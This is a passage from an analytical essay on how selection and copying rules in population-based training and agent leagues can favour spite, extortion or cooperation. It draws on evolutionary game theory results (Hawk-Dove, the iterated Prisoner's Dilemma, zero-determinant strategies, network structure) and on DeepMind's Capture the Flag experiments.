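All of these rules compare agents by how well they do against the population. In *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, Morgan and Steiglitz (2003) instead modeled agents that play a match in pairs, after which the one that did worse copies the other. They wanted to know whether spite could evolve in animals, but their model applies to any kind of copying.

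Write x_i for the share of the population that plays strategy i, and a_ij for the payoff to i when it meets j. Agents meet in random pairs. After each meeting, the one with the lower score may switch to the other's strategy, with a probability proportional to the gap between their scores. The share of strategy i then changes at the rate

dx_i/dt = x_i · Σ_j x_j (π_ij − π_ji),

where π_ij is the score that counts for i when it is compared with j. If this is i's average payoff against the whole population, the result is the standard equation, in which a strategy grows when it beats the population's average. If it is the payoff from their own match, π_ij is simply a_ij. Morgan and Steiglitz mix the two, giving the match a weight α between 0 and 1:

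π_ij = (1 − α) · (i's average payoff) + α · a_ij.

Putting this into the first equation and collecting terms gives

dx_i/dt = x_i · [Σ_j x_j (a_ij − α·a_ji) − (1 − α) · (population average)].

This has the same form as the standard equation, with a_ij − α·a_ji in place of a_ij. Selection works as if every agent lost α points for each point its opponent earned. In the spiteful act described earlier, an agent loses 1 point and its rival loses 3. The act changes the agent's effective payoff by −1 + 3α, so selection favors it when α exceeds one third.

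A larger population doesn't remove the incentive to harm an opponent, because bystanders that the agent hasn't harmed don't count in a head-to-head comparison. Small populations can produce spite for a separate reason, even when agents are compared on their average scores.

In Hawk-Dove, the effective payoffs to the player in the row become:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (1 − α)(V − C)/2 | V |
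| **Dove** | −αV | (1 − α)V/2 |

A Dove that retreats from a Hawk used to get 0. It now gets less than that, because its opponent has won the prize. A fight between two Hawks hurts less than before, since each Hawk's injury is offset by the other's. Setting the two strategies' averages equal gives the share of Hawks at which the population settles:

h = (V/C) · (1 + α)/(1 − α).

When α = 0, the equilibrium share of Hawks is the usual V/C. It reaches 1 at α = (C − V)/(C + V), and at or above that value Hawks take over completely, even though the harm from fighting exceeds the value of the prize.

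Morgan and Steiglitz simulated 1,000 agents with V = 0.4 and C = 0.6, starting from anywhere between 100 and 900 Hawks. The populations converged to the predicted numbers. The last column follows from their payoffs:

| α | Hawks among 1,000 agents | Average payoff per contest |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 667 | 0.07 |
| **0.1** | 815 | 0.00 |
| **0.2** | 1,000 | −0.10 |
| **0.4** | 1,000 | −0.10 |

A population of Doves would average 0.20. Giving the match result a weight of 10% removes nearly all of what agents still gain at α = 0, and a weight of 20% leaves them worse off than if they had never met.

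Morgan and Steiglitz expect α to be small in natural populations, because an animal's survival usually depends on more than one encounter. In training, the developer chooses α and can set it to 1 by having two agents play a match and the loser copy the winner.

The weight α needed to break cooperation depends on the game. In a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each. An agent that always defects earns 14 against tit for tat, which gets 9. In a population of tit-for-tat players, the defector's effective payoff is 14 − 9α, while each tit-for-tat player's is 30 − 30α. The defector does better only if α is above 16/21, or about 0.76. Cooperation therefore survives more head-to-head copying here than in the Hawk-Dove simulation, where the Doves were gone at α = 0.2. At α = 1, though, tit for tat cannot resist defectors, because it can never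 finish a match ahead of its partner.

PBT's binary tournament picks two members and compares their overall scores, which they may have earned against different opponents. Despite its name, it doesn't copy the winner of a direct match, so α is 0 in Morgan and Steiglitz's terms, unless the developer computes the scores from a match between the two.

### Why zero-sum games escape the distortion

In a symmetric zero-sum game, where both players choose from the same strategies, a_ji = −a_ij. The effective payoff becomes

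a_ij − α·a_ji = a_ij + α·a_ij = (1 + α) · a_ij.

Every payoff grows by the same factor, so each strategy's best response stays the same. In rock-paper-scissors with α = 1, for example, a win counts as 2 instead of 1 and a loss as −2 instead of −1. The population follows the same path, only faster. The same is true when payoffs are win probabilities, which add up to 1 instead of 0, because adding the same constant to every payoff gives no strategy an advantage.

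In a zero-sum game, harming a rival is the same as helping oneself, so a rule that rewards agents for harming rivals adds no new incentive. Head-to-head copying can favour spite only in games where both players can lose together, as two fighting Hawks do. Years of successful training on Go or StarCraft are therefore little evidence about whether a copying rule is safe in a trading or bargaining game.

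### What learning between copies changes

The agents in these models play one fixed strategy and never learn, whereas PBT agents spend most of their time learning. In the original PBT paper's game experiments, each agent trained for between one and ten million steps before it could copy again, which is long enough for a copied Hawk to learn a different strategy.

Learning can undo some of what copying does. Once a model population is all Hawks, it stays that way, because no agent can start playing Dove. A learning agent surrounded by Hawks earns more by retreating, and may discover this by trial and error. A neural network can also mix fighting and retreating by itself, either by fighting 58% of the time or by fighting only when it expects to win. The population then doesn't need the right numbers of pure Hawks and Doves, and the swings caused by truncation matter less.

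But learning can also make the distortion worse if agents copy their goals along with their weights. Suppose each agent learns from its own internal rewards, and copying passes these on. Head-to-head copying would then favour agents whose internal rewards include a bonus for a rival's losses, and learning would make those agents better at causing those losses. The outcome of a real training run depends on how often agents copy, how quickly they learn and what they inherit, none of which appear in the models.

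### Capture the Flag

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents had internal rewards of this kind. Two teams of two play for five minutes on a map that changes every game. A player scores by taking the other team's flag back to its own base, and can tag opponents to send them back to theirs. Rewards for winning came too rarely for agents to learn from them alone, so Jaderberg and colleagues gave each of the 30 agents its own table of rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or seeing a teammate score. The initial values were random in size, but positive for events that helped the team and negative for events that hurt it.

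To favour even games, the matchmaking system picked one agent at random, then drew three others, with higher odds for those whose estimated chance of beating it was closer to 50%. A player that the first agent would beat 90% of the time was about 18 times less likely to be drawn than an evenly matched one. The system then split the four into teams at random, so an agent's opponent in one game could be its teammate in the next.

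The system periodically compared an agent with a randomly chosen one, using their Elo ratings to estimate how a team of two copies of the first would do against two copies of the second. If the gap was large enough, the weaker agent copied the stronger one's weights, internal rewards and hyperparameters. The paper states that an agent copies when its chance of winning is "less than 70%". Read literally, that would have strong agents copying weaker ones, so presumably the stronger agent's chance had to be above 70%. After copying, each inherited value had a 5% chance of changing by 20% up or down.

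Although this rule compared agents in pairs, it gave them no reason to be spiteful, because their ratings came from games against the whole population. Even if copying had depended on head-to-head results, it would not have distorted the game, since a game between two teams is zero-sum. Teammates also won or lost together, so an agent that hogged the flag in ways that hurt its team would have lost more games, and its rating would have fallen.

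What evolved fits this analysis. Early in training, the agents' internal rewards put a lot of weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for letting the other side score both doubled. The agents were becoming more hostile to opponents, but they were also becoming better partners. Jaderberg and colleagues tested this by removing the opponents and counting how many flags a pair of identical agents could bring home together:

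| Training method | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| **Self-play with the game's standard points** | 9 |
| **Population with the game's standard points** | 14 |
| **Population with evolved internal rewards** | 23 |
| **The same, with a network that works on two timescales** | 37 |

None of these agents had trained on this task. Under the standard points, a player gets 6 for its own capture and 5 for a teammate's, but nothing when a teammate picks up or returns a flag. Replacing the standard points with rewards that evolved according to team wins raised the total from 14 to 23. Part of that gain may come from better navigation rather than better teamwork.

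*Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019) describes a tournament in which 40 human players rated the agents as more collaborative than the human participants. Pairs of humans captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than pairs of agents. Fast reactions explain only part of this gap. When the researchers trained new agents with a 267-millisecond delay, similar to human reaction time, strong human players still won only 21% of their games against them.

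The copying rule left some weaknesses in the agents. The two professional games testers, who could talk to each other, first played on a single complicated map that the agents had never trained on. After six hours they were winning consistently, having mapped the routes the agents usually took and coordinated their captures to avoid those routes. This stopped working when the map changed every game, as it had in training, and the testers won 25% of games. Against the agents with delayed reactions, they won 30%.

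Jaderberg and colleagues list PBT's greediness and the difficulty of keeping a population diverse among the limits of their method. In the original PBT paper's experiments, populations of ten or fewer gave more erratic and sometimes worse results, because too few distinct members survived the copying. A similar loss of diversity may be part of why no agent in the population found what the testers found. An equally possible reason is that no agent played the same map often enough for its opponents' habits to be worth learning.

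Capture the Flag is good evidence that agents become good at whatever the copying rule measures. The rule measured team wins, and training produced agents that were hard to beat and helpful to their teammates. The experiment is weak evidence about exploitation between partners, because partners' interests never diverged during a match.

### Selecting by rating

Newer systems also use ratings to decide which policies survive, even when no agent copies another's weights. In *PolicyEvolve* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes policies as ordinary code. It reads the three highest-rated programs in a pool, along with notes on why past programs won or lost, and writes a new one. The new program joins the pool once it wins at least 60% of its games against programs already there. Until then, the model keeps reviewing the program's matches and revising it.

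The model creates new programs by rewriting earlier ones, so it can combine ideas from three parents and make changes to fix a weakness, which PBT's random perturbations can't do. Lv and colleagues tested the system on a wrestling game in which two round robots try to push each other out of a ring. After 20 rounds of improvement, the final program won every match against four simpler alternatives, including one written with a single request to the model.

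Its matchmaking may be narrower than intended. To test new programs against a range of strong players, the system draws opponents with a probability proportional to e^R, where R is a program's Elo rating. But a lead of only 10 points makes a program about 22,000 times more likely to be drawn, and a single win between equals puts the winner 32 points ahead. Unless the system rescales the ratings first, new programs will play the top-rated one almost every time, and a program that has found that opponent's weakness could pass the 60% test.

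*Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1* (2026) describes a similar entry rule for agents that plan race strategy. A policy enters the pool when its Elo rating is 10 points above the best so far, and only the top-ranked policies serve as opponents. A 10-point lead corresponds to winning 51.4% of the time, while PolicyEvolve's 60% threshold corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. The lower threshold admits policies that are only slightly better, but it also admits more that met it by luck.

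Rating agents by wins does no harm in wrestling, where winning is the only goal, but in a mixed-motive game it brings back the distortion that Morgan and Steiglitz found, even if every agent plays the whole population. Elo records only who won, so a developer who applies it to Hawk-Dove has to count the higher payoff in each contest as a win. A Hawk then beats every Dove, two Hawks each win half their fights, and two Doves draw. If h is the share of Hawks and a draw counts as half a win, a Hawk's average result is 1 − h/2 and a Dove's is (1 − h)/2. The Hawk's average is therefore always higher by one half, regardless of the share of Hawks or how much payoff Hawks lose by fighting each other.

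Copying by rating would therefore turn the whole population into Hawks. With a prize of 2 and a penalty of 10 for losing a fight, agents would lose an average of 4 points per contest, whereas they would gain 0.8 at the stable mixture of 20% Hawks. Each agent's rating would still look normal despite this loss.

Copying by average payoff avoids this. Another option would be to rank agents on several measures, as Dushatskiy and colleagues do in their version of PBT. In that version, one agent clearly outranks another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Suppose the measures were an agent's own payoff and its partner's. A Hawk always leaves its partner with less than a Dove would, so it could never clearly outrank a Dove, but a Dove would clearly outrank a Hawk whenever Hawks were too common. Dushatskiy and colleagues tried their method only on classifiers,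 for example to balance accuracy against fairness, so its effect on agents that play one another remains untested.

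## When does selection favour extortion?

Copying agents by average payoff removes the incentive to hurt rivals just to finish ahead of them, but an agent can still raise its own average by pushing partners into unfair terms. Whether such an agent spreads depends mainly on the size of the population and whether it has to play others like itself.

### How one player can fix the shares

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that one player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can fix the relationship between both players' scores, whatever the other does. That player needs to remember only the previous round. A longer memory gives the other player no advantage, because some strategy with a one-round memory would produce the same scores.

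Press and Dyson called these strategies zero-determinant, after a determinant in their proof that the strategy sets to zero. Extortion strategies are the ones that enforce

s_X − P = χ(s_Y − P),

where s_X and s_Y are the average payoffs of the extortioner and its partner, P is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ is the extortion factor, which is greater than 1.

Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2013), in *Evolution of extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma games*, give a simpler proof. The extortioner starts from its own last move, counted as 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. It then adds a small multiple of

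(own payoff − P) − χ(partner's payoff − P),

and the result is its chance of cooperating in the next round. Over a long match these additions have to average zero, since otherwise its rate of cooperation would eventually rise above 1 or fall below 0. The expression itself must therefore average zero too, which is the extortion relation.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an extortion factor of 3 and a multiple of 1/26, the strategy looks like this:

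| Previous round | Value of the expression | Chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 2 − 3 × 2 = −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| **Only the extortioner cooperated** | −1 − 3 × 4 = −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| **Only the partner cooperated** | 4 − 3 × (−1) = 7 | 0 + 7/26 = 7/26 |
| **Both defected** | 0 − 3 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

Against a partner that always cooperates, the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11. It averages 41/11 (about 3.73), and its partner averages 21/11 (about 1.91). The partner can't do better, because any defection lowers both scores. A higher extortion factor would raise the extortioner's score against this partner, up to a limit of 4.33, but leave the partner with almost nothing to gain from cooperating.

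A partner that learns can end up in the same position without understanding why. Press and Dyson simulated a partner playing against a fixed extortioner with a factor of 5. The partner repeatedly made small changes to its strategy, each of which raised its own score. In all ten runs they plotted, the extortioner ended up with its maximum score of 3.94 and the partner with 1.59. They did not prove that this always happens.

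A partner that realises the extortioner might change its strategy can also refuse to cooperate until the extortioner offers better terms, even though this lowers both players' payoffs in the meantime. Refusing is pointless against an extortioner that never changes, such as a frozen agent in a league.

### Winning every match and losing the population

Extortioners do badly against each other. Each one's gain over mutual defection would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gain nothing. Two extortioners therefore each get 1 point a round, the same as two defectors.

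Compare the extortioner with win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy that repeats its last move if the partner cooperated and switches if the partner defected. With the same payoffs and an extortion factor of 3, the player in the row averages:

| | Against an extortioner | Against win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 1.00 | 2.36 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 1.45 | 3.00 |

The extortioner beats win-stay, lose-shift by 2.36 to 1.45. But win-stay, lose-shift earns more than an extortioner would against either an extortioner or another win-stay, lose-shift player, so in a large population it has the higher average payoff whatever the mix of strategies. Selection by average payoff would eliminate the extortioners even though they never lose a match.

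Extortioners can coexist with unconditional cooperators, as Hawks do with Doves. With these payoffs, both earn the same, about 2.5 points a round, when extortioners make up four ninths of the population. But the mixture doesn't last, because a single defector entering that population would earn 3.2. Hilbe and colleagues compared extortion with tit for tat, win-stay lose-shift, always cooperating and always defecting. None of the Nash equilibria they found included extortioners.

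### Very small populations

These comparisons assume a population so large that every agent faces the same mix of opponents. In a small population, each agent faces a different mix because it can't meet itself. Schaffer (1988), in *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, showed that this difference makes selection favour spite.

Neill (2004), in *Evolutionary stability for large populations*, sets out the payoffs. Suppose N agents all play one another. One is a mutant with strategy A, and the other N − 1 are residents with strategy X. The mutant meets only residents, so it averages E(A, X). Each resident meets N − 2 other residents and the mutant, so it averages

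[(N − 2) · E(X, X) + E(X, A)] / (N − 1).

The mutant therefore scores higher than the residents when

E(A, X) − E(X, A)/(N − 1) > E(X, X) · (N − 2)/(N − 1).

The right-hand side is the same for every mutant, so selection favours the mutant with the largest left-hand side, which is its own payoff minus 1/(N − 1) times a resident's payoff against it.

This is the expression that Morgan and Steiglitz derived for head-to-head copying, with their weight α equal to 1/(N − 1). Their formula for Hawk-Dove then gives the evolutionarily stable probability of fighting as (V/C) · N/(N − 2), up to a maximum of 1. With a prize of 2 and a fighting cost of 10:

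| Number of agents | Weight on the opponent's payoff | Probability of fighting | Average payoff per contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1 | 100% | −4.00 |
| **12** | 1/11 (0.091) | 24% | 0.71 |
| **30** | 1/29 (0.034) | 21% | 0.77 |
| **Infinite** | 0 | 20% | 0.80 |

A population of 12 learning agents, as in AlphaStar, or 30, as in Capture the Flag, would therefore fight only slightly more than an infinite population. With two agents, selection depends entirely on which one scores higher.

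The effect is similar when all the agents compete at once. In *Evolutionary Equilibrium in Contests with Stochastic Participation*, Gu, Hehenkamp and Leininger (2018) studied contests in which agents spend effort to improve their chance of winning a prize. They found that evolution leads n agents to spend n/(n − 1) times as much as they would in a Nash equilibrium. Two agents spend twice as much, 12 spend 9% more and 30 spend 3% more. When each agent's chance of winning is proportional to its effort, two agents together spend as much as the prize is worth.

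Whether the weight is negligible also depends on how much an agent loses by inflicting harm. In a population of 30, if an act loses the agent 1 point, selection favours it only if the opponent loses more than 29. Few games allow an agent to do so much harm at so little loss to itself. Cooperation by tit for tat is also fairly safe, since in the ten-round game from the previous section a lone defector outscores the other agents only in a population of two.

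The result is different when an agent can harm others without lowering its own payoff, because even a tiny weight then decides the outcome. Neill gives an example in which residents earn 2 against each other, while a mutant earns 2 against a resident and leaves it with 0. A lone mutant outscores the average resident in a finite population of any size. Among 30 agents, though, it averages 2 against the residents' 1.93, so a copying rule that relies on noisy scores would often miss the difference. Mutants also do badly against each other in this game, and they lose their advantage once there are three of them.

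### Extortion in populations of different sizes

Schaffer's argument also limits when extortion can last. Suppose everyone is an extortioner and a mutant appears that cooperates enough to earn g points more than mutual defection in each match. Each extortioner earns χg more from its match with the mutant, but that is only one of its N − 1 matches, so the mutant is ahead when N − 1 > χ. An extortion factor of 3 is enough to resist a lone mutant in a population of three, but not in one of five.

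Among 30 agents, the extortion factor would have to exceed 29. A partner that always cooperates would then earn about 1.11 points a round, barely more than it would get from mutual defection. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen, 2013) likewise found that extortion is stable only in small populations, and only if the extortioners demand enough. Even when extortion is stable, the population gains nothing from it, because extortioners earn only the mutual-defection payoff from each other.

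Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund show how population size matters with a game in which cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives its partner 3. Two agents play win-stay, lose-shift, and three are extortioners with a factor of 100. The extortioners average 0.57 points and the other two 0.51. In an infinite population with the same proportions, the extortioners would average 0.45 and the others 0.81.

They then simulated populations of 2 to 100 agents. Two random agents compared their average payoffs, and the first switched to the second's strategy with probability

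1 / (1 + exp[s(π_A − π_B)]),

where π_A and π_B are the averages of the first and second agents, and s is the strength of selection. New strategies arose at random from the whole range of those with a one-round memory, ten million in all. Extortion was more common than chance would predict only in populations of up to about ten. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limit was about 20. In larger populations, agents mostly played something close to win-stay, lose-shift, and average payoffs were much higher.

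The researchers also ran a version in which agents could play themselves. Extortion then lost its advantage in small populations too, which is good evidence that the advantage had come from the missing self-play matches. AI agents, unlike biological ones, can play themselves, and Ficici and Pollack note in *Effects of Finite Populations on Evolutionary Stable Strategies* that algorithms which evolve agents against one another commonly allow it. A developer with a small population could therefore remove this source of extortion and spite by counting each agent's games against itself as often as its games against any other agent.

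These results are for two-player games. *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games* (2021) looked at larger groups and found that generous strategies needed a larger population to succeed as the group grew from two to three to five players. In groups of ten, selection favoured extortioners over unconditional cooperators in populations of any size. A population large enough to prevent extortion in two-player games may therefore be too small when many agents share one resource.

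### From extortion to generosity

Extortioners can help cooperation get started in larger populations. A lone agent playing win-stay, lose-shift among constant defectors keeps trying to cooperate and loses points each time, so it rarely spreads. But extortioners and defectors earn the same against each other, so extortioners can become common by chance. Agents playing win-stay, lose-shift gain points against extortioners and can then take over.

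When Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund let only defectors and win-stay, lose-shift players compete, defectors dominated at every population size. Adding extortioners allowed win-stay, lose-shift to dominate in large populations, although adding tit for tat worked slightly better. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen instead blocked all mutants close to extortion. Average payoffs fell at every population size, and the larger populations almost never reached cooperation.

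Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that another kind of zero-determinant strategy does much better. A generous strategy enforces

R − s_X = g(R − s_Y),

where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation and g is greater than 1. If the partner defects and both fall short of R, the generous player takes the larger loss. It can never finish ahead of its partner, but two generous players earn the full R from each other.

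Defectors can invade a population that is too generous. Stewart and Plotkin proved that, under weak selection, no other strategy has a selective advantage over a generous one as long as g is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1). This limit is 1 for two agents, which rules out any generosity. It rises to 1.77 for 12 agents and 1.90 for 30, and approaches 2 as the population grows.

In simulations, 1,000 populations of 100 agents started with extortion strategies and, on average, evolved to generosity. In a broader simulation that allowed every strategy based only on the previous round, selection favoured generous strategies in all but very small populations. The populations spent over 100 times longer near the most robust generous strategies than expected by chance. In very small populations, extortioners were abundant and generous strategies were almost absent.

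Generous strategies may not last. When everyone cooperates, unconditional cooperators earn as much as generous players, so they can spread by chance. Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen found that this allows selfish strategies to return, and the cycle can then repeat. Larger populations cooperated more of the time.

### Making extortion backfire

Press and Dyson held the extortioner's strategy fixed and let its partner learn. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, instead looked for fixed strategies for the partner, which they call unbending, against which an extortioner earns less the more it demands. An extortioner that adjusts its demands to maximise its payoff then has to lower its extortion factor towards 1, where both players earn the same.

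Generous strategies are one example. With g = 2 and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Chen and Fu's formula gives these results:

| Extortion factor | Extortioner's average | Generous player's average |
|---|---|---|
| **Close to 1** | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| **1.5** | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| **3** | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| **10** | 2.05 | 1.11 |

A learner rewarded for its own payoff would have reason to lower its demands, but one rewarded for winning would not, because the extortioner still wins every match.

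An optimisation algorithm produced an unbending strategy, PSO Gambler, before Chen and Fu described the category. PSO Gambler always cooperates after mutual cooperation, but only about half the time after it cooperates and its partner defects. It resists extortioners in well-mixed populations, and *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports a similar effect on networks.

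Extortion also depends on the payoffs. If a lone cooperator loses so much that the pair would do better by both defecting, the extortion relation can apply to losses. In Chen and Fu's example, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −3, an extortioner with a factor of 2 loses twice as much as its win-stay, lose-shift partner: it averages −0.45 and the partner −0.23.

Experiments suggest that people's resistance to extortion depends on whether the extortioner seems likely to back down. Chen and Fu describe earlier work in which people cooperated much less with extortionate computer players. The computer players still outscored them, but both sides scored much lower as a result. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, by contrast, people knew they were playing a computer and had long enough to learn how it behaved. They ended up cooperating with extortionate programs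 about as much as with generous ones. By the end, more than half of the extortionate programs had higher average scores than mutual cooperation would have given them.

### Separate populations and league roles

Extortioners have better prospects when they belong to one population and their partners to another, because extortioners then never play each other. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated 40 hosts, each with its own group of 20 symbionts (organisms that live in or on a host). Hosts and symbionts played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with each other, and each side evolved separately. All of them cooperated at the start.

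When hosts and symbionts evolved at similar speeds, both ended up defecting. When symbionts evolved 200 times faster, they first gained by defecting. But over time the hosts adopted extortion strategies, and cooperating became the symbionts' best response. The hosts ended up earning more than they would have from mutual cooperation, while the symbionts earned close to nothing.

Evolving slowly helped the hosts keep their partners' cooperation. Once partners cooperate unconditionally, an extortioner can earn even more by always defecting, but the partners then stop cooperating. A slowly evolving population doesn't switch to constant defection quickly enough to cause this. Biologists call the advantage of evolving slowly the Red King effect. Hilbe and colleagues show it in two typical runs, one for each speed, so the size of the hosts' advantage may not carry over to other settings.

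A league that trained agents to bargain could create a similar division if its main exploiters played only main agents, as in AlphaStar's league. If frequent restarts made the exploiters adapt faster, the main agents, which developers keep, would be more likely to become extortioners.

This seems doubtful for two reasons. First, each simulated host had its own symbionts, so a host that pushed them into cooperating kept most of the benefit. But AlphaStar's main exploiters faced all three main agents, so one main agent could have taken advantage of exploiters that another had taught to cooperate. Second, the simulation had a very large difference in speed, and nothing suggests that ordinary league roles differ by a factor of 200. The risk would be greater in a league that gave each main agent its own training partners and updated those partners far more often than the agent itself.

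## Can limiting who meets whom keep exploitation out?

The hosts in Hilbe and colleagues' simulation could keep extorting their partners because they never played one another. A developer can instead make agents meet their own kind more often than they would by chance. This is called assortment, and it favours cooperation because cooperators get more of each other's help, while exploiters meet other exploiters more often.

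### When like meets like

Suppose cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner b. If agents meet at random, cooperators and defectors receive equal help, so defectors stay ahead by c. Now suppose each agent meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise. A cooperator's chance of receiving help is then higher than a defector's by exactly r, and cooperation spreads when

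rb > c.

This is Hamilton's rule, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton used to explain why animals help their relatives. *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and “The Logic of Decision”* (Skyrms, 2002) derives it from meeting probabilities alone, so it applies whether individuals of the same type meet through kinship, recognition or a matchmaking rule.

Suppose c = 1, b = 3 and half the agents cooperate. With r = 0.4, cooperators meet other cooperators 70% of the time and average 0.7 × 3 − 1 = 1.1, while defectors meet cooperators 30% of the time and average 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. With r = 0.3, cooperators average 0.95 and defectors 1.05. Cooperators do better whenever r is above one third, whatever share of the population they make up.

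The rule takes this simple form only when costs and benefits add up separately. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting gains an agent 2 points against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Cooperators can invade once r exceeds one third, but they take over only once it exceeds one half. At r = 0.4, the population settles at one third cooperators.

Hawks are easier to keep out. Adding assortment to the Hawk-Dove payoffs changes the stable share of Hawks from V/C to

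h = V/C − r/(1 − r).

With a prize of 2 and a fighting cost of 10, the share of Hawks falls from 20% at r = 0 to zero at r = 1/6, because Hawks fight each other too often.

Filling a population with copies doesn't by itself create assortment. After several copy steps in population-based training, many agents may be near-identical cooperators, but if everyone plays everyone, a defector meets those cooperators as often as they meet each other and keeps its advantage.

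### When unlike agents meet

Matchmaking can also make agents meet their own type less often than they would by chance. Forber and Smead (2014), in *The evolution of fairness through spite*, show that this favours spite under a simple condition. If matchmaking deliberately pairs an agent with a different type with probability r, an act that lowers the agent's score by c and its partner's by h spreads when r > c/h. For example, giving up 1 point to make a rival lose 3 spreads when r is above one third. The spite found in very small populations is a weak version of this effect.

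Main exploiters in a league like AlphaStar's are an extreme case of restricted matchmaking, since they play only main agents. In a mixed-motive game, this restriction would encourage spite if the copying rule compared exploiters with main agents. If it compared exploiters only with each other, harming a main agent would not improve an exploiter's standing.

Forber and Smead also found that negative assortment can make offers fairer. They studied the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split a resource and a responder accepts or rejects. After a rejection, both get nothing. In their version, a proposer could offer half or only 10%, and responders either accepted anything or rejected unfair offers. Each agent played both roles equally often. They simulated 10,000 populations from random starting points:

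| Negative assortment | Everyone makes unfair offers and accepts them | Everyone makes fair offers | Mixture of spiteful and fair agents | Average share of fair offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 71% | 29% | 0% | 29% |
| **0.10** | 59% | 27% | 14% | 34% |
| **0.15** | 0% | 27% | 73% | 61% |
| **0.30** | 0% | 24% | 76% | 44% |

The spiteful agents make unfair offers but reject them from others. A responder that rejects a 10% offer loses 0.1 while the proposer loses 0.9, so this spite is advantageous once negative assortment exceeds one ninth. Fair proposers survive because rejecting an even split makes both agents lose the same amount, which gives the responder no relative gain. Much is wasted, since two spiteful agents that meet reject each other's offers and both get nothing.

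Positive assortment helps a lot in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did almost nothing here. Between 71% and 73% of populations still ended up unfair at every level of assortment r up to 0.3. Two unfair agents take turns getting 90%, so on average they do as well together as two fair ones.

### Neighbours

Agents that play and copy only their neighbours end up surrounded by agents that use the same strategy, even when no one assigns them to groups. In 1992, Martin Nowak and Robert May put cooperators and defectors on a grid where each site adopted the strategy of the highest scorer nearby. Cooperators survived in clusters, where those in the interior played only other cooperators.

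A cluster's fate depends on its edge. Let mutual cooperation be worth 1 and mutual defection 0, with T for defecting on a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. If each agent has eight neighbours, a cooperator on a straight edge has five cooperating neighbours and three defecting ones, and scores 5 + 3S. The defector facing it has three cooperating neighbours and scores 3T. The cluster therefore grows when

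T < S + 5/3.

EvoLudo, a website of interactive models of evolutionary games, gives this as the rough limit for cooperators to survive, and adds that noise tends to lower it. The usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are well outside the limit, since a cooperator on the edge of the cluster scores 15 and the defector facing it scores 20. At best the cluster avoids shrinking, because the edge cooperators copy the cooperators just behind them, who score 24.

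A grid doesn't help in every game. EvoLudo reports that spatial structure inhibits cooperation in Hawk-Dove. An agent in that game does best by doing the opposite of its neighbours, which hinders clusters of Doves.

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues, in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, worked out how many neighbours cooperation can tolerate. A cooperator pays c for each of its k neighbours, and each neighbour gains b. At every step a random agent dies, and its neighbours compete to fill the empty site with a copy of themselves, with odds proportional to their fitness. Provided payoffs affect fitness only slightly and the population is much larger than k, selection favours cooperation when

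b/c > k.

The reason is that a cooperator competing for the site has, on average, one more cooperating neighbour than a defector competing for it. Its advantage is therefore b, minus the ck it spends on helping. But the result depends on how replacement works:

| Replacement rule | Selection favours cooperation when |
|---|---|
| **A random agent dies and its neighbours compete for the site** | b/c > k |
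| **A random agent keeps its strategy or imitates a neighbour, with odds proportional to fitness** | b/c > k + 2 |
| **An agent chosen by fitness replaces a random neighbour** | Never |

On a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, a benefit of 3 for a cost of 1 is enough under the death rule, but imitation requires a benefit of more than 4.

When an agent chosen by fitness replaces a neighbour, cooperation fails because the competing cooperator and defector are next to each other. The cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour elsewhere than the defector does, but the defector also has the cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same help, and only the cooperator loses fitness by giving it. Chen, McAvoy and Nowak (2016) proved in *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* that no starting arrangement of cooperators and defectors avoids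 this failure.

*Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* finds more generally that the network helps cooperation when an agent's neighbours compete on fitness to reproduce or to avoid dying. When an agent is instead chosen by fitness from the whole population, and one of its neighbours is chosen at random, the conditions for cooperation are the same as with no network.

The usual copying rules in population-based training rank agents across the whole population and can put a copy of a strong agent anywhere. Limiting matchmaking to neighbours would therefore achieve little unless the developer also limited copying to neighbours and gave each agent few partners. Having few partners conflicts with the main purpose of a league, which is to expose agents to many different opponents. A network with a few well-connected agents might ease this conflict. According to *Dynamics of collective cooperation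 under personalised strategy updates*, the benefit required for cooperation falls below the average number of neighbours when better-connected agents change strategy less often.

### Extortion on a network

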